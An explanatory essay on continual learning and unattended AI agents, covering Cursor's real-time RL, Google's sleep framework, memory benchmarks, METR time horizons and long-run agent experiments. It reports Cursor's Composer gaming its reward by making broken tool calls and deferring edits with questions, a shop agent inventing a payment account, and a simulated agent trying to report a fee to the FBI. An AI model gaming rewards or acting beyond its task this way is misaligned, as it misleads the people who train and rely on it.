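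Training also needs a signal of which outputs were good, and a lot of data. A text note can record Harker's habit after a single explanation, but *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that even a month's record of one job is far too little to train on reliably. The firm in the invoice example would probably have too little data if it tried to train its agent every night on its own invoices.

### Cursor's training on its users' reactions

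Cursor gets enough data by pooling it across users. It first applied the method to Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and each suggestion a user accepts or rejects can serve as a training signal.

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer pieces of work, so the signal is less direct. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe the five-hour cycle in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor collects billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from sessions with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. It uses the rewards to adjust all of the model's weights, tests the new version for any serious loss of ability, and releases it if it passes. Cursor keeps the cycle short because the signal is noisy and training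 works best on data from the same version that it is updating.

In a comparison between groups of users, the method increased the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. The gains are modest, but they come from real work, and Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work. Cursor initially discarded examples in which Composer had called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are harder to fool than a simulated test,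 which seems right for broken code, since the user soon finds out. But how often a model trained this way asks for help may depend on how its developer scores questions as well as on how much help it needs.

Cursor's method still needs people, because Composer learns from their reactions. Most sessions are still short, and Composer gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work in the background for longer, with users returning every few hours or less often. Feedback would then be rarer but clearer, because users would be judging finished work.

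Pooling also limits what the model can learn. Composer improves at what Cursor's users want in general, but that process would not teach it how one supplier numbers its invoices. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organisations.

### Google's sleep framework

*The sleep framework* (Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni, Google Research, October 2026) proposes a way for a model to move what it has recently learned into its weights without overwriting older knowledge. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) gives the details.

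Behrouz and colleagues use a model with stages of memory between the short-lived context and the frozen weights. These stages are a chain of blocks of weights, in which some blocks update often and others rarely. An update to a fast block can erase what that block has learned. So before each one, the model stops taking in new information and passes the contents of the fast block to a slower one:

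1. The program calculates the fast block's new weights but doesn't apply them yet.
2. It adds a small set of fresh weights to the slower block. It treats the model as it was before the update as a teacher, and the updated model with its fresh weights as a student. It then trains the fresh weights, and only those, until the student behaves like the teacher.
3. It applies the update, clears out any weights that previous sleeps had added to the fast block, and switches on the fresh ones in the slower block.

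The second step uses no outside data. The student writes text, and the program nudges the student's word probabilities towards the teacher's. The student also continues passages that the teacher wrote and earns a reward for matching them in meaning and wording. The older weights in the slower block stay frozen, which protects the knowledge in them, but the model uses up some spare capacity each time it sleeps.

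In the next phase, called dreaming, the model reads some material and writes its own training examples about it, while the program switches in randomly chosen parts of the network to encourage unusual combinations. The program selects the most promising examples, trains a separate copy of the model on each one, and rewards the model for examples that improved the copy's performance. Behrouz and colleagues describe this as learning without human supervision, but the program still needs a test of whether a copy has improved. For a passage of text, questions with known answers are enough. For invoices, the firm would need a reliable way to tell which payments were right, and it currently relies on the clerk for much of that.

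In one experiment, models studied 200 passages and then answered 974 questions about them without seeing the text. A model not trained on the passages got 31.9% right, and ordinary training barely helped, at 32.0%. SEAL, an earlier method in which a model writes its own training examples, reached 43.2%. The best version of sleep reached 46.2%, but only 36.2% without dreaming, the step in which the model writes its own examples as in SEAL. Most of the improvement therefore came from those examples. Even the best version got fewer than half the questions right, and an agent with a text file could look up the answers.

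A translation experiment comes closer to testing the hard part of continual learning, which is keeping old knowledge while learning new things. Models learned two languages that were new to them, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. Models that relied on the context window alone lost most of what they had gained. The version with the most sleep stages did nearly as well as when it learned each language separately. Sleep also outperformed elastic weight consolidation on three tests in which a model had to learn new categories of text without forgetting the old ones.

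The models had roughly 1 to 8 billion weights, making them much smaller than leading commercial models, and one of the reasoning results rests on only eight test puzzles. The experiments show that a model can consolidate new knowledge with much less forgetting than simpler methods cause, but none had an agent do a job over weeks, so they don't show that an agent could learn accounts work.

### Which products learn from one session to the next

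Several widely used products already retain something between sessions, mostly as text.

| Product | What changes | Who gets the change |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Short stored memories | The individual user |
| Claude Code | Project notes and documentation | Agents that read the same files |
| OpenClaw | Text files the agent can edit | The owner's agent |
| Cursor Tab and Composer | Weights | Cursor's users in general |

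None of these products retrains a separate model for each customer on that customer's daily work. *Prosaic Continual Learning* suggests two reasons a vendor might not want to. A customer with its own weights would have to retrain them whenever a better model came out, and the vendor would lose the savings from processing many customers' requests together on the same weights. A text file avoids both problems, because a new model can read it on the day of release and customers can still share the same weights.

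At present, nearly all the updates that could replace the clerk's explanations are text. The weight updates in commercial use make the agent better at its kind of work, which saves a different type of human effort.

### Measuring learning apart from ability

An agent can do well on a series of tasks because it learns from them or because it was good at them to begin with. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, separate the two by running each system twice, once with its memory intact and once with everything wiped between tasks. The difference in reward is the gain. To compare different kinds of work, they divide it by the room that the system had for improvement:

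normalised gain = (r_memory − r_wiped) / (r_max − r_wiped)

Each r is an average reward, and r_max is the highest average possible. If a system scores 0.4 without memory and 0.55 with it, and the maximum is 1, its gain is 0.15 / 0.6, or 25%. The benchmark has six streams of tasks, each with a pattern that the agent can discover only through experience:

- 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure table names, which changes format halfway through
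- 90 radio scans, from which the agent maps the channels in use, including those of transmitters that go silent for long periods
- 120 rounds of poker against an opponent with exploitable habits
- 20 clinical studies with inconsistent definitions, from which it estimates patients' survival
- 19 software issues in a single codebase
- 12 sales forecasts for furniture shops

The simplest system keeps its entire history in the context window. "Notepad" adds notes that the model rewrites as it goes, Mem0 extracts memories and retrieves the ten most relevant, and ACE maintains a playbook that it updates after every task. Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, from the company that helped build the benchmark, still listed the original twelve systems in late November 2026, with slightly different scores from the June paper. These are eight of them:

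| System and model | Gain, June paper | Gain, November leaderboard | Cost of a full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | 24.1% | $30 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 24.1% | $39 |
| Mem0, GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | 22.4% | $18 |
| Full history, GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | 18.9% | $18 |
| Full history, Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | 19.5% | $50 |
| Notepad, Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | 18.2% | $32 |
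| Notepad, GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | 15.6% | $14 |
| ACE, GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | 7.7% | $63 |

Even the best systems closed only about a quarter of the gap. The leading system in the June paper learned on the sales forecasts, the radio scans and the database, but hardly at all on the other three streams. Experts had confirmed that the clinical studies contained a learnable pattern, but no system found it. On the database, systems often kept an early wrong assumption even after feedback showed that answers based on it were wrong. It isn't clear how these results compare with human performance, because Snorkel AI is still working on human scores for some tasks.

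Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history works better than systems designed to manage memory. That is true of Sonnet with a notepad, but on the leaderboard, Mem0 produces a larger gain for GPT-5.4 than the plain history does, at the same cost. Mem0 still had a lower total reward, because it started from a lower score without memory. The comparison also favours the plain history because the streams contain only 12 to 120 tasks. Six months of invoices would not fit in a context window, so the agent would have to choose what to keep.

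The choice of tasks in a benchmark of this type can make learning look easier or harder. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares streams of coding, research and language reasoning tasks. Some streams are designed so that later tasks can reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures, while "naive" streams don't guarantee this. The reusable streams revealed clear differences between memory designs. On naive streams, and on new tasks held back for testing, memory often helped little and sometimes made results worse.

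The scores listed for Shu and colleagues include 66.7% accuracy on a first pass through a set of coding tasks and 64.6% on a second, and 90% and 89% on two passes through research tasks. Repetition evidently didn't help, but without scores for an agent that has no memory, we can't tell how much learning contributed to the first-pass results. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) also arranges its five streams of 100 subtasks so that agents can reuse skills. Results on streams like these are closer to a best case. Memory probably suits invoice processing fairly well, because the same suppliers come back every month, but a general office assistant may face something closer to a naive stream.

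Snorkel AI's leaderboard has no models newer than April 2026, so it leaves out more than half a year of progress. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* has newer results. Agents play the board game ten times, taking notes as they go, and Epoch AI counts only the better of their last two scores. It then subtracts the score the same model gets in two attempts without practice. In July 2026 the difference was either negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with practice in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. Epoch AI also found that more capable models took better notes.

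Five extra objectives out of 21 is a real improvement, and it came within about three months without any change to a model's weights during play. But Epoch AI also tried 18 playthroughs and dropped them in September because the extra practice made so little difference. If agents learn most of what they will learn in the first ten attempts, a six-month deployment may teach them less than its length suggests.

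### Whether written notes are enough

*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that an agent doesn't need to change its weights to learn a job. It can instead keep a short list of things to remember at all times and detailed documentation to consult when necessary. In the essay's example, which uses invented figures, a model has a context window of a million tokens and needs half of it for the current task. If it does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of permanent notes on each, it can work for 50 days before the notes fill the other half. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, it can work for over a year. By then the developer will have released a better model, which inherits the notes and shortens them.

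The essay also proposes a way to train models to write better notes. After a model finishes a task, the developer would give its notes to a fresh copy of the model, set the copy a mix of similar and unrelated tasks, and reward the original for how well the copy did, with a penalty for length. The unrelated tasks would teach models when to ignore a note. The proposal is only a sketch, with no experiment to support it, but it targets the steps where text memory fails. The results on Earthborne Rangers fit the essay's prediction that notes would improve as models did.

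Steven Byrnes, who researches AI safety, argues that a model's weights have to change if it is to make open-ended scientific progress over long periods. His view is plausible if we consider a language model that has read nothing written after 1930. Its developer could put modern physics and biology in an enormous context window, or train the model on the same material. Most people would expect better research from the trained model. In a mature field, a researcher has to be fluent in many interdependent ideas to have new ones, and models still seem to handle large amounts of interconnected material in their context poorly. The translation experiment in *Language Models Need Sleep* also supports his view. Models that relied on context alone could not retain two new languages learned in sequence, though those models were small.

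*Prosaic Continual Learning* concedes part of this. It says that notes can give an agent the right information, but that becoming more intelligent has to wait for the next model. It also suggests that the two positions differ partly in timing. If developers released new models every day instead of every couple of months, and trained each one on the previous day's lessons, that would be continual learning through weights. A commenter on the essay agrees that notes may be enough, but thinks the essay overestimates how hard some weight-based learning would be.

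No benchmark has settled the matter. Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that keep their weights fixed, and Behrouz and colleagues didn't test working agents. But the two sides are mostly talking about different kinds of work. Thousands of people do accounts, and a model learns a great deal about the trade from what they have written. It lacks local knowledge, such as Harker's half-invoices, the manager's preferences and the location of the delivery records, but nearly all of that fits in a sentence or two. Someone inventing a new field has no such body of writing to learn from and has to build each idea on the last.

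Some ordinary jobs also involve knowledge that is hard to write down. Patel's editors developed a feel for which clips would work, and an experienced bookkeeper may sense that an invoice is odd before she can say why. An agent could store hundreds of past examples instead of a rule, but it would depend on retrieving the right ones. Byrnes's argument might therefore apply to skills like these as well as to scientific discovery. It is much weaker for the clerk's instructions about Harker, because she can already put them into words.

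## How long an agent can work without help

According to the third premise, the invoice agent could work for months without the clerk if it wrote down everything she told it and found the right note every time. But people measure how long an agent works in several ways, and the figures can differ greatly.

### Three measures of duration

One measure of how long an agent can work is the time a person would need for the same task, and another is the time the agent runs. For an unattended run, the measure that matters is how long the agent can go before a person has to step in.

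When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, it said the model had kept working on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. METR estimated that the same model had a 50% chance of completing a software task that would take a person 1 hour and 53 minutes. Both figures could be right, because Anthropic reported clock time, while METR used the time a person would need as a measure of difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading its figures as how long an agent can work by itself. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, but an agent can also run for hours because it is stuck.

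Clock time doesn't show how much help the agent had, either. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour by mid-August. OpenAI hasn't shown that this produces 3.1 times as much science, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the cases where agents succeeded at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

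The time before a person has to step in is the hardest of these to measure. People sometimes interrupt an agent that would have managed alone. If nobody interrupts an agent for a month, it may have needed no help, or nobody may have been checking its work.

It also matters whether a long run is one long task. METR would count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, since different people could do them in parallel. By the same reasoning, an agent that spends six months handling 2,500 invoices, each of which would take a person ten minutes, is doing ten-minute tasks. Replacing a firm's accounting system would count as a long task, because each decision depends on earlier ones. Months of unattended work should therefore be much easier to achieve with invoices. But memory makes the invoices less independent, because an incorrect note the agent saves in January can affect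 hundreds of later ones.

### METR's time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how long a task an agent can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it with 170 tasks and 12 models. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and records how long they take. It then runs each agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results:

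P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a person, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. METR also reports the 80% horizon, which is shorter.

Measured time horizons have risen quickly. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this too conservative. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human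 Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

If that trend continued, the horizon would reach six months of human work in about 17 months. But METR's headline figures use the 50% threshold, at which an agent fails half the time. That failure rate is too high for work such as paying suppliers. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short.

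The exact horizons are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR's suite had few tasks hard enough for it. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November suite has longer tasks, but most of its human completion times are estimates. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which reduced some recent horizon estimates by up to 20%.

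Outside analysts have found that the trend is more reliable than the individual figures. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested different ways of treating the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were consistently too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, even though both are tenfold increases.

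METR's horizons are limited evidence about memory because its tasks are self-contained. The people who attempt them, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers, know as little about the background as the agent does. So the horizon grew from under two hours to a working week on tasks that don't require anything an agent could have remembered from an earlier job. This growth fits Greenblatt's view that forgetting wasn't the main limit, but we can infer little from it about how much memory would add in a job that depends on local knowledge, where memory should help most.

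### Judgement and real work

METR's original tasks also have clear criteria for success, and agents do worse on tasks without them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one new task, METR asked models to design AI evaluations that its researchers could use, and none of the designs was useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while every model was clearly below it a year earlier. METR has only a few tasks of this kind, so it is hard to say how fast models are improving at them.

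*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

Judging by OpenAI's internal data, its agents seem to reach a 50% success rate without help on tasks that take a human around two or three hours, while METR's figure for a recent OpenAI model is about a week. The agents succeeded without help on 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks, double the rate in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate.

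Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap is much larger at higher reliability. At 80% success, Naam estimates that the horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's data for the same models are 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. But METR didn't measure those horizons directly; they were converted from a general index of capability. Some of the employees' requests may also have been impossible. Real requests are often vague or incomplete, though, and an agent working alone has to deal with them or recognise that it can't. These objections make the size of Naam's ratios doubtful, but I don't see how they could eliminate the gap.

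### How small errors add up

A long run consists of many steps, and an agent can go wrong at any of them. If each step carries a chance p of a failure that nobody corrects, the chance that n steps all go well is:

P(clean) = (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn)

An agent with a 0.1% chance of failing at each step completes 1,000 steps without a failure 37% of the time. If memory prevents 80% of those failures, the chance of failing at each step falls to 0.02%, and the agent completes 1,000 steps without a failure 82% of the time. But it completes 10,000 steps without a failure only 14% of the time. Raising that to 90% would require memory to prevent about 99% of the original failures.

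How much an agent's failures matter depends on the work. If the invoice agent takes four steps per invoice, it processes 2,500 invoices in 10,000 steps. A 14% chance of a clean run means an average of two failures in six months, compared with ten without memory. Many firms would accept that from a bookkeeper, provided neither failure was a large payment to a fraudster. But in a project where every step builds on the last, a single early failure could spoil everything after it.

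The formula assumes that steps are independent and that the risk stays constant, but METR's results suggest that failures aren't independent. Among tasks close to GPT-5's 50% horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt were a separate coin flip, six attempts would all have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Much of the risk therefore depends on the type of task, and retrying won't help with tasks the agent always fails.

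When failures cluster like this, more runs finish without a failure, but the others contain more failures on average. Suppose half of all runs have no risk of failure and the other half have a 0.2% risk per step. The average risk is still 0.1% per step, but 57% of 1,000-step runs finish without a failure, compared with 37% when every run has the same 0.1% risk. The remaining runs average 2.3 failures each, up from 1.6.

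Memory is best at preventing repeated failures, but it can't prevent the first one. An agent that pays Harker wrongly in January and learns from it will pay correctly in February, but its run already contains an error. The 82% figure therefore holds only if the agent already has the relevant lessons when it starts. The agent also needs to be told about its mistakes, usually by the clerk in the invoice example.

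Self-correction can help as much as memory. An agent that errs on 1% of its steps and corrects 90% of those errors leaves 0.1% of its steps wrong. If it corrected 99% of them, that rate would drop to 0.01%, and it would have a 37% chance of completing 10,000 steps with no uncorrected errors. Errors are easier to catch in some jobs than in others. A coding agent can run a test and try again, but an agent that sends money to the wrong account may never detect the mistake.

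Memory can also add errors, as it did in an earlier experiment when models repeatedly rewrote their own lessons. Suppose memory cuts the risk of failure to 0.02% per step at first, but bad notes add 0.02 percentage points every 1,000 steps. By step 4,000, the agent is as likely to fail at each step as it would be without memory. Past about 8,000 steps, it is less likely to have got that far without failing than if it had never kept notes. These rates are invented, but they show why a memory that helps for a week could do harm over six months if nobody maintains it.

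### A shop, a simulated business and a compiler

Long experiments give a better idea of what goes wrong. In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. Anthropic described the experiment that June in *Project Vend*. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over the messaging service Slack. It kept notes on things like its cash balance because the full history wouldn't fit in its context window. People from Andon Labs regularly helped by restocking the shelves when it asked, but they didn't help run the business.

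The agent lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and let people talk it into discounts. It didn't accept a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15. When an employee questioned the point of a staff discount in a shop where nearly all the customers were staff, the agent agreed and announced that it would end discounts, but within days it was offering them again.

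Forgetting may explain why the agent brought back the discounts, but not its mistakes with the cubes and the soft drinks, which it could have avoided by comparing two prices. Anthropic ran a second phase later in 2025 with newer models, better tools for tracking stock and customers, and a requirement to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The shop mostly stopped losing money. Because several things changed at once, including the checking requirement, which doesn't address forgetting, we can't tell how much the better records contributed.

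Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs tested the same kind of work in a simulation, *Vending-Bench* (2025), in which an agent runs a vending machine business. A run could use more than 20 million tokens without human help. The agent could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens, but it had a notepad and two searchable stores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet started each run with $500 and finished with about $2,200 on average, more than the one person who tried it. But its worst run ended below $500, and every model failed in some runs. Agents forgot orders or wrongly assumed that deliveries had arrived, then went off on tangents and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude tried to report the business's $2 daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

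Backlund and Petersson found no clear link between when an agent failed and when its context window filled up. If lost context were the main cause, we would expect more failures after that point. Agents did forget orders, so memory was part of the problem, but an agent that misreads a delivery date and can't recover would probably still fail with perfect notes.

The most successful of these projects was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run. In early 2026, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write one for the language C. The work took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. Each session started with an empty context, so the agents kept progress notes and instructions in the shared project files. Carlini didn't approve their steps, but he wrote the tests they used to check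 their progress, and he changed those tests when he saw the agents going wrong.

The agents produced a compiler of about 100,000 lines that could compile the core of the Linux operating system. Towards the end, new features and fixes kept breaking things that already worked, and Carlini concluded that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's ability. Still, the agents had done two weeks of useful work from written notes, even though they forgot everything between sessions. They also had an unusually good way to find their mistakes, because they could compare their compiler's results with those of an established one. A firm can't check its invoices this way, because it wouldn't need the agent if it already had a program that always gave the right payment.

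All three experiments used models that are now well behind today's best. Current agents would probably avoid many of the shop's mistakes, and the second phase suggests that ordinary business procedures would prevent some of the others.

### Work that builds on earlier work

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests how well agents extend their own programs. An agent writes a program to a specification, then has to add to it as the specification changes. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent decides how to organise the code, so a choice that works at the first checkpoint can make later ones much harder.

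None of the 15 agents solved any problem from start to finish, and the best passed 14.8% of the checkpoints. The code also got worse as it grew, even when it passed. It was 2.3 times as wordy as the code in 473 open-source Python projects and twice as "eroded", which roughly means that more of its complexity was concentrated in a few large functions. The human projects also got worse over time, but less often and by less.

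Forgetting doesn't seem to be the main reason, because the agent can still read its earlier work in the code. It may have lost its reasons for a design, and a note could preserve those, but a note wouldn't improve a poor design. Orlanski and colleagues published these results in March, so newer agents would probably pass more checkpoints. It is less certain that their code would be easier to keep changing. Developers can easily train a model to pass a test, but the problems caused by poor structure appear only several changes later.

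The same thing could happen to the invoice agent's notes. Each new exception might be correct on the day the agent adds it, and every payment that week might go through. By June the agent could have forty special rules for Harker where one general rule would do, and some of them might conflict.

### Which failures memory would prevent

| What went wrong | Likely main cause | Would better memory help? |
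|---|---|---|
| The shop brought back its discounts | Forgetting, or giving in to customers | Probably, in part |
| The shop sold goods below cost | Judgement | Only after someone pointed out the loss |
| Simulated businesses forgot orders | Forgetting | Yes |
| Simulated businesses misread deliveries and didn't recover | Reliability | A little |
| Fixes to the compiler broke older features | Reliability | In part |
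| Code in SlopCodeBench became bloated | Judgement | A little |
| Coding agents stopped for passwords or approval | Missing authority | No |

These causes overlap, and sorting them takes some guesswork. An agent with a better memory might develop better judgement if it could see how its past decisions turned out. But forgetting clearly caused only one failure in the table, and the agents in that case already had somewhere to write their orders down.

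The third premise is therefore too strong. An agent that never forgot could still misjudge a price, build on a bad design or reach a point where it had no permission to continue. The premise is most plausible for short, separate tasks with quick and reliable feedback, where a few mistakes do little harm. Processing routine invoices is fairly close to this, except that feedback on a wrong payment can take weeks. For long projects whose steps depend on one another, the evidence so far is against the premise, although the length of tasks agents can complete is growing fast enough that this could change within a couple of years.

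A firm could also get months of work from an agent that isn't flawless, if the agent reliably stopped to ask when it was unsure. The clerk might then hear from it twice a week and otherwise leave it alone. But the agent would have to recognise which invoices it is likely to get wrong, and the shop's agent showed no sign of doubt when it priced the metal cubes.

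## Why companies want agents that learn and work unattended

If the invoice agent contacts the clerk only twice a week, the firm already has most of the savings available from automation. Whether it would also want to eliminate those two weekly conversations depends on why it wanted a learning agent.

### The cost of attention

Suppose a clerk costs $60 an hour and an agent needs ten minutes of her time for every hour it works. She can look after six agents, and her time adds $10 to the cost of each agent-hour. If memory cuts the ten minutes to one, she can look after sixty agents and her time adds only $1. Eliminating that last minute would save just $1 more per agent-hour. Whenever agents already need little help, a company saves little by eliminating it.

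Human attention is getting scarcer at companies that use many agents. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's filing puts self-building AI at the threshold*, reports that Anthropic's internal use of Claude, valued at list prices, overtook its payroll in April. Anthropic presumably pays less than list price to run its own model, but its employees still have a lot of Claude's work to keep track of.

Delays while an agent waits for a person can be more expensive for a firm than the person's time. An agent that stops with a question at six in the evening may wait fifteen hours for an answer that takes one minute. An agent processing invoices can set a doubtful one aside and continue with the others, but an agent replacing the firm's accounting system may not be able to continue, because its later steps depend on the answer. Firms therefore have the most to gain from fully unattended runs on long projects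 whose steps depend on one another, but agents are still bad at finishing such projects alone.

### Explaining things once

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, thinks human workers are valuable because they learn small, specific tasks on the job, without anyone building a training pipeline for each one. Patel describes a dinner with a biologist whose work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher at the table said it would be easy to train a model for that. Patel thinks it wouldn't be worthwhile to build a pipeline for the way one laboratory prepares its slides, and then another for its next small task, when most jobs involve a hundred such tasks a day.

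An agent that could learn this way would also be easier to hire than a person. Patel says it could read a firm's messages and files in minutes, and a firm that had found a good agent could copy it without risking a bad hire.

But somebody still has to tell the agent which dots are macrophages. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative says that businesses want models that improve from feedback. In an office, much of that feedback comes from the staff. Wanting to avoid repeated explanations doesn't give a firm a reason to do without the person who gives them. Her knowledge may become more valuable, since a single explanation could be useful for years.

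Patel also argued that AI companies earned far less than the tens of trillions of dollars that knowledge workers earn each year because their models couldn't do most of this work. But the companies' revenue has since grown quickly. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this growth may come from coding, which Patel treated as an exception, but customers will evidently pay a lot for agents that can't retain what they learn.

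### Pooling what copies learn

Copies of an agent could also merge what each has learned, which employees can't do. Patel relays a suggestion from the researcher Beren Millidge that specialised agents could do jobs and send what they learn to a central model, which would absorb it in batches. The company with the most agents at work might then improve fastest and attract even more customers. Patel says that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has described fully solving continual learning as "game set match".

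Patel doubts that anyone will get such a lead. He expects the first thousand consulting agents to learn a lot, the next thousand less, and the millionth hardly anything new. He suggests the gains might follow a power law. For example, if every tenfold increase in agents removed a fifth of the remaining errors, going from a thousand agents to a million would still leave about half of them (0.8³ ≈ 0.51). He also expects continual learning to improve gradually, with rivals copying each advance, and to take another five to ten years to reach human level.

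A vendor can pool the lessons its agents learn while keeping humans in the loop. It needs many agents at work and permission to learn from its customers' data. Some customers will probably refuse, because they won't want a competitor's agent to learn how they negotiate discounts. If the vendor merges lessons in batches, its staff can test each new version before releasing it.

### When results take weeks

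Some work produces no clear result for weeks. Harker may not complain about a missed payment until it sends its monthly statement, and by then an agent without memory has no record of what it did or why. Even an agent with a good memory would learn slowly if it tried one thing at a time and each result took six weeks, because it would see only about four results in six months. It would therefore benefit from other agents' experience.

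A person who approves each step can interfere with this kind of learning. Suppose the agent proposes paying a supplier early because it expects a better discount in the autumn. A clerk reviewing the payment sees the cost but not the later discount, so she may refuse. If the agent learns from her refusal, it won't learn whether paying early would have earned the discount.

### Learning from the world instead of from people's judgement

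Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, and David Silver, who led the work on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, have made this problem central to their research. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that good human data for training models is running out, and that models trained on it can't go far beyond what people already know. If an expert scores each action before anyone sees its consequences, the agent can't discover a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton want agents to learn over long streams of experience from "grounded" rewards, such as exam results, energy use or profit.

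Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics system that started with about a hundred thousand formal proofs. It generated a hundred million more by trial and error, using a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Silver and Sutton think today's methods can extend this approach to the real world. But their best examples come from mathematics and games, where a computer can score an attempt immediately and a failed attempt does no harm.

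People would still have a role. In one proposed design, a user sets a goal such as getting fitter, and a neural network combines signals such as heart rate and sleep into a reward. The user occasionally says how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the reward, so a little human feedback could guide a lot of independent learning.

This would mostly replace people as teachers, which doesn't mean they should stop authorising actions. The invoice agent could learn from late fees and suppliers' complaints, but neither would warn it about a fraudulent payment before the money had gone. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that agents pursuing long-term goals would give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and so would need to be very trustworthy. They also hope that such agents could change course when they notice people are worried, and that people could correct a bad reward by trial and error.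 That seems reasonable for fitness advice, but less so for large payments.

Both men have since founded companies to pursue these ideas. Silver's company trains agents by reinforcement learning without any human data, according to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*. Sutton founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Sutton also calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". Sequoia is a venture capital firm, so its pages are better evidence of the founders' aims than of whether their approaches will work.

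### Why AI research is the strongest case

AI companies probably have the most to gain from agents that learn to do AI research. Human researchers improve over years of proposing experiments and seeing which ones fail. Agents could collectively run far more experiments, but much of what each one learns is lost when its context ends. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that developers can also watch this work closely, because it happens inside their own companies.

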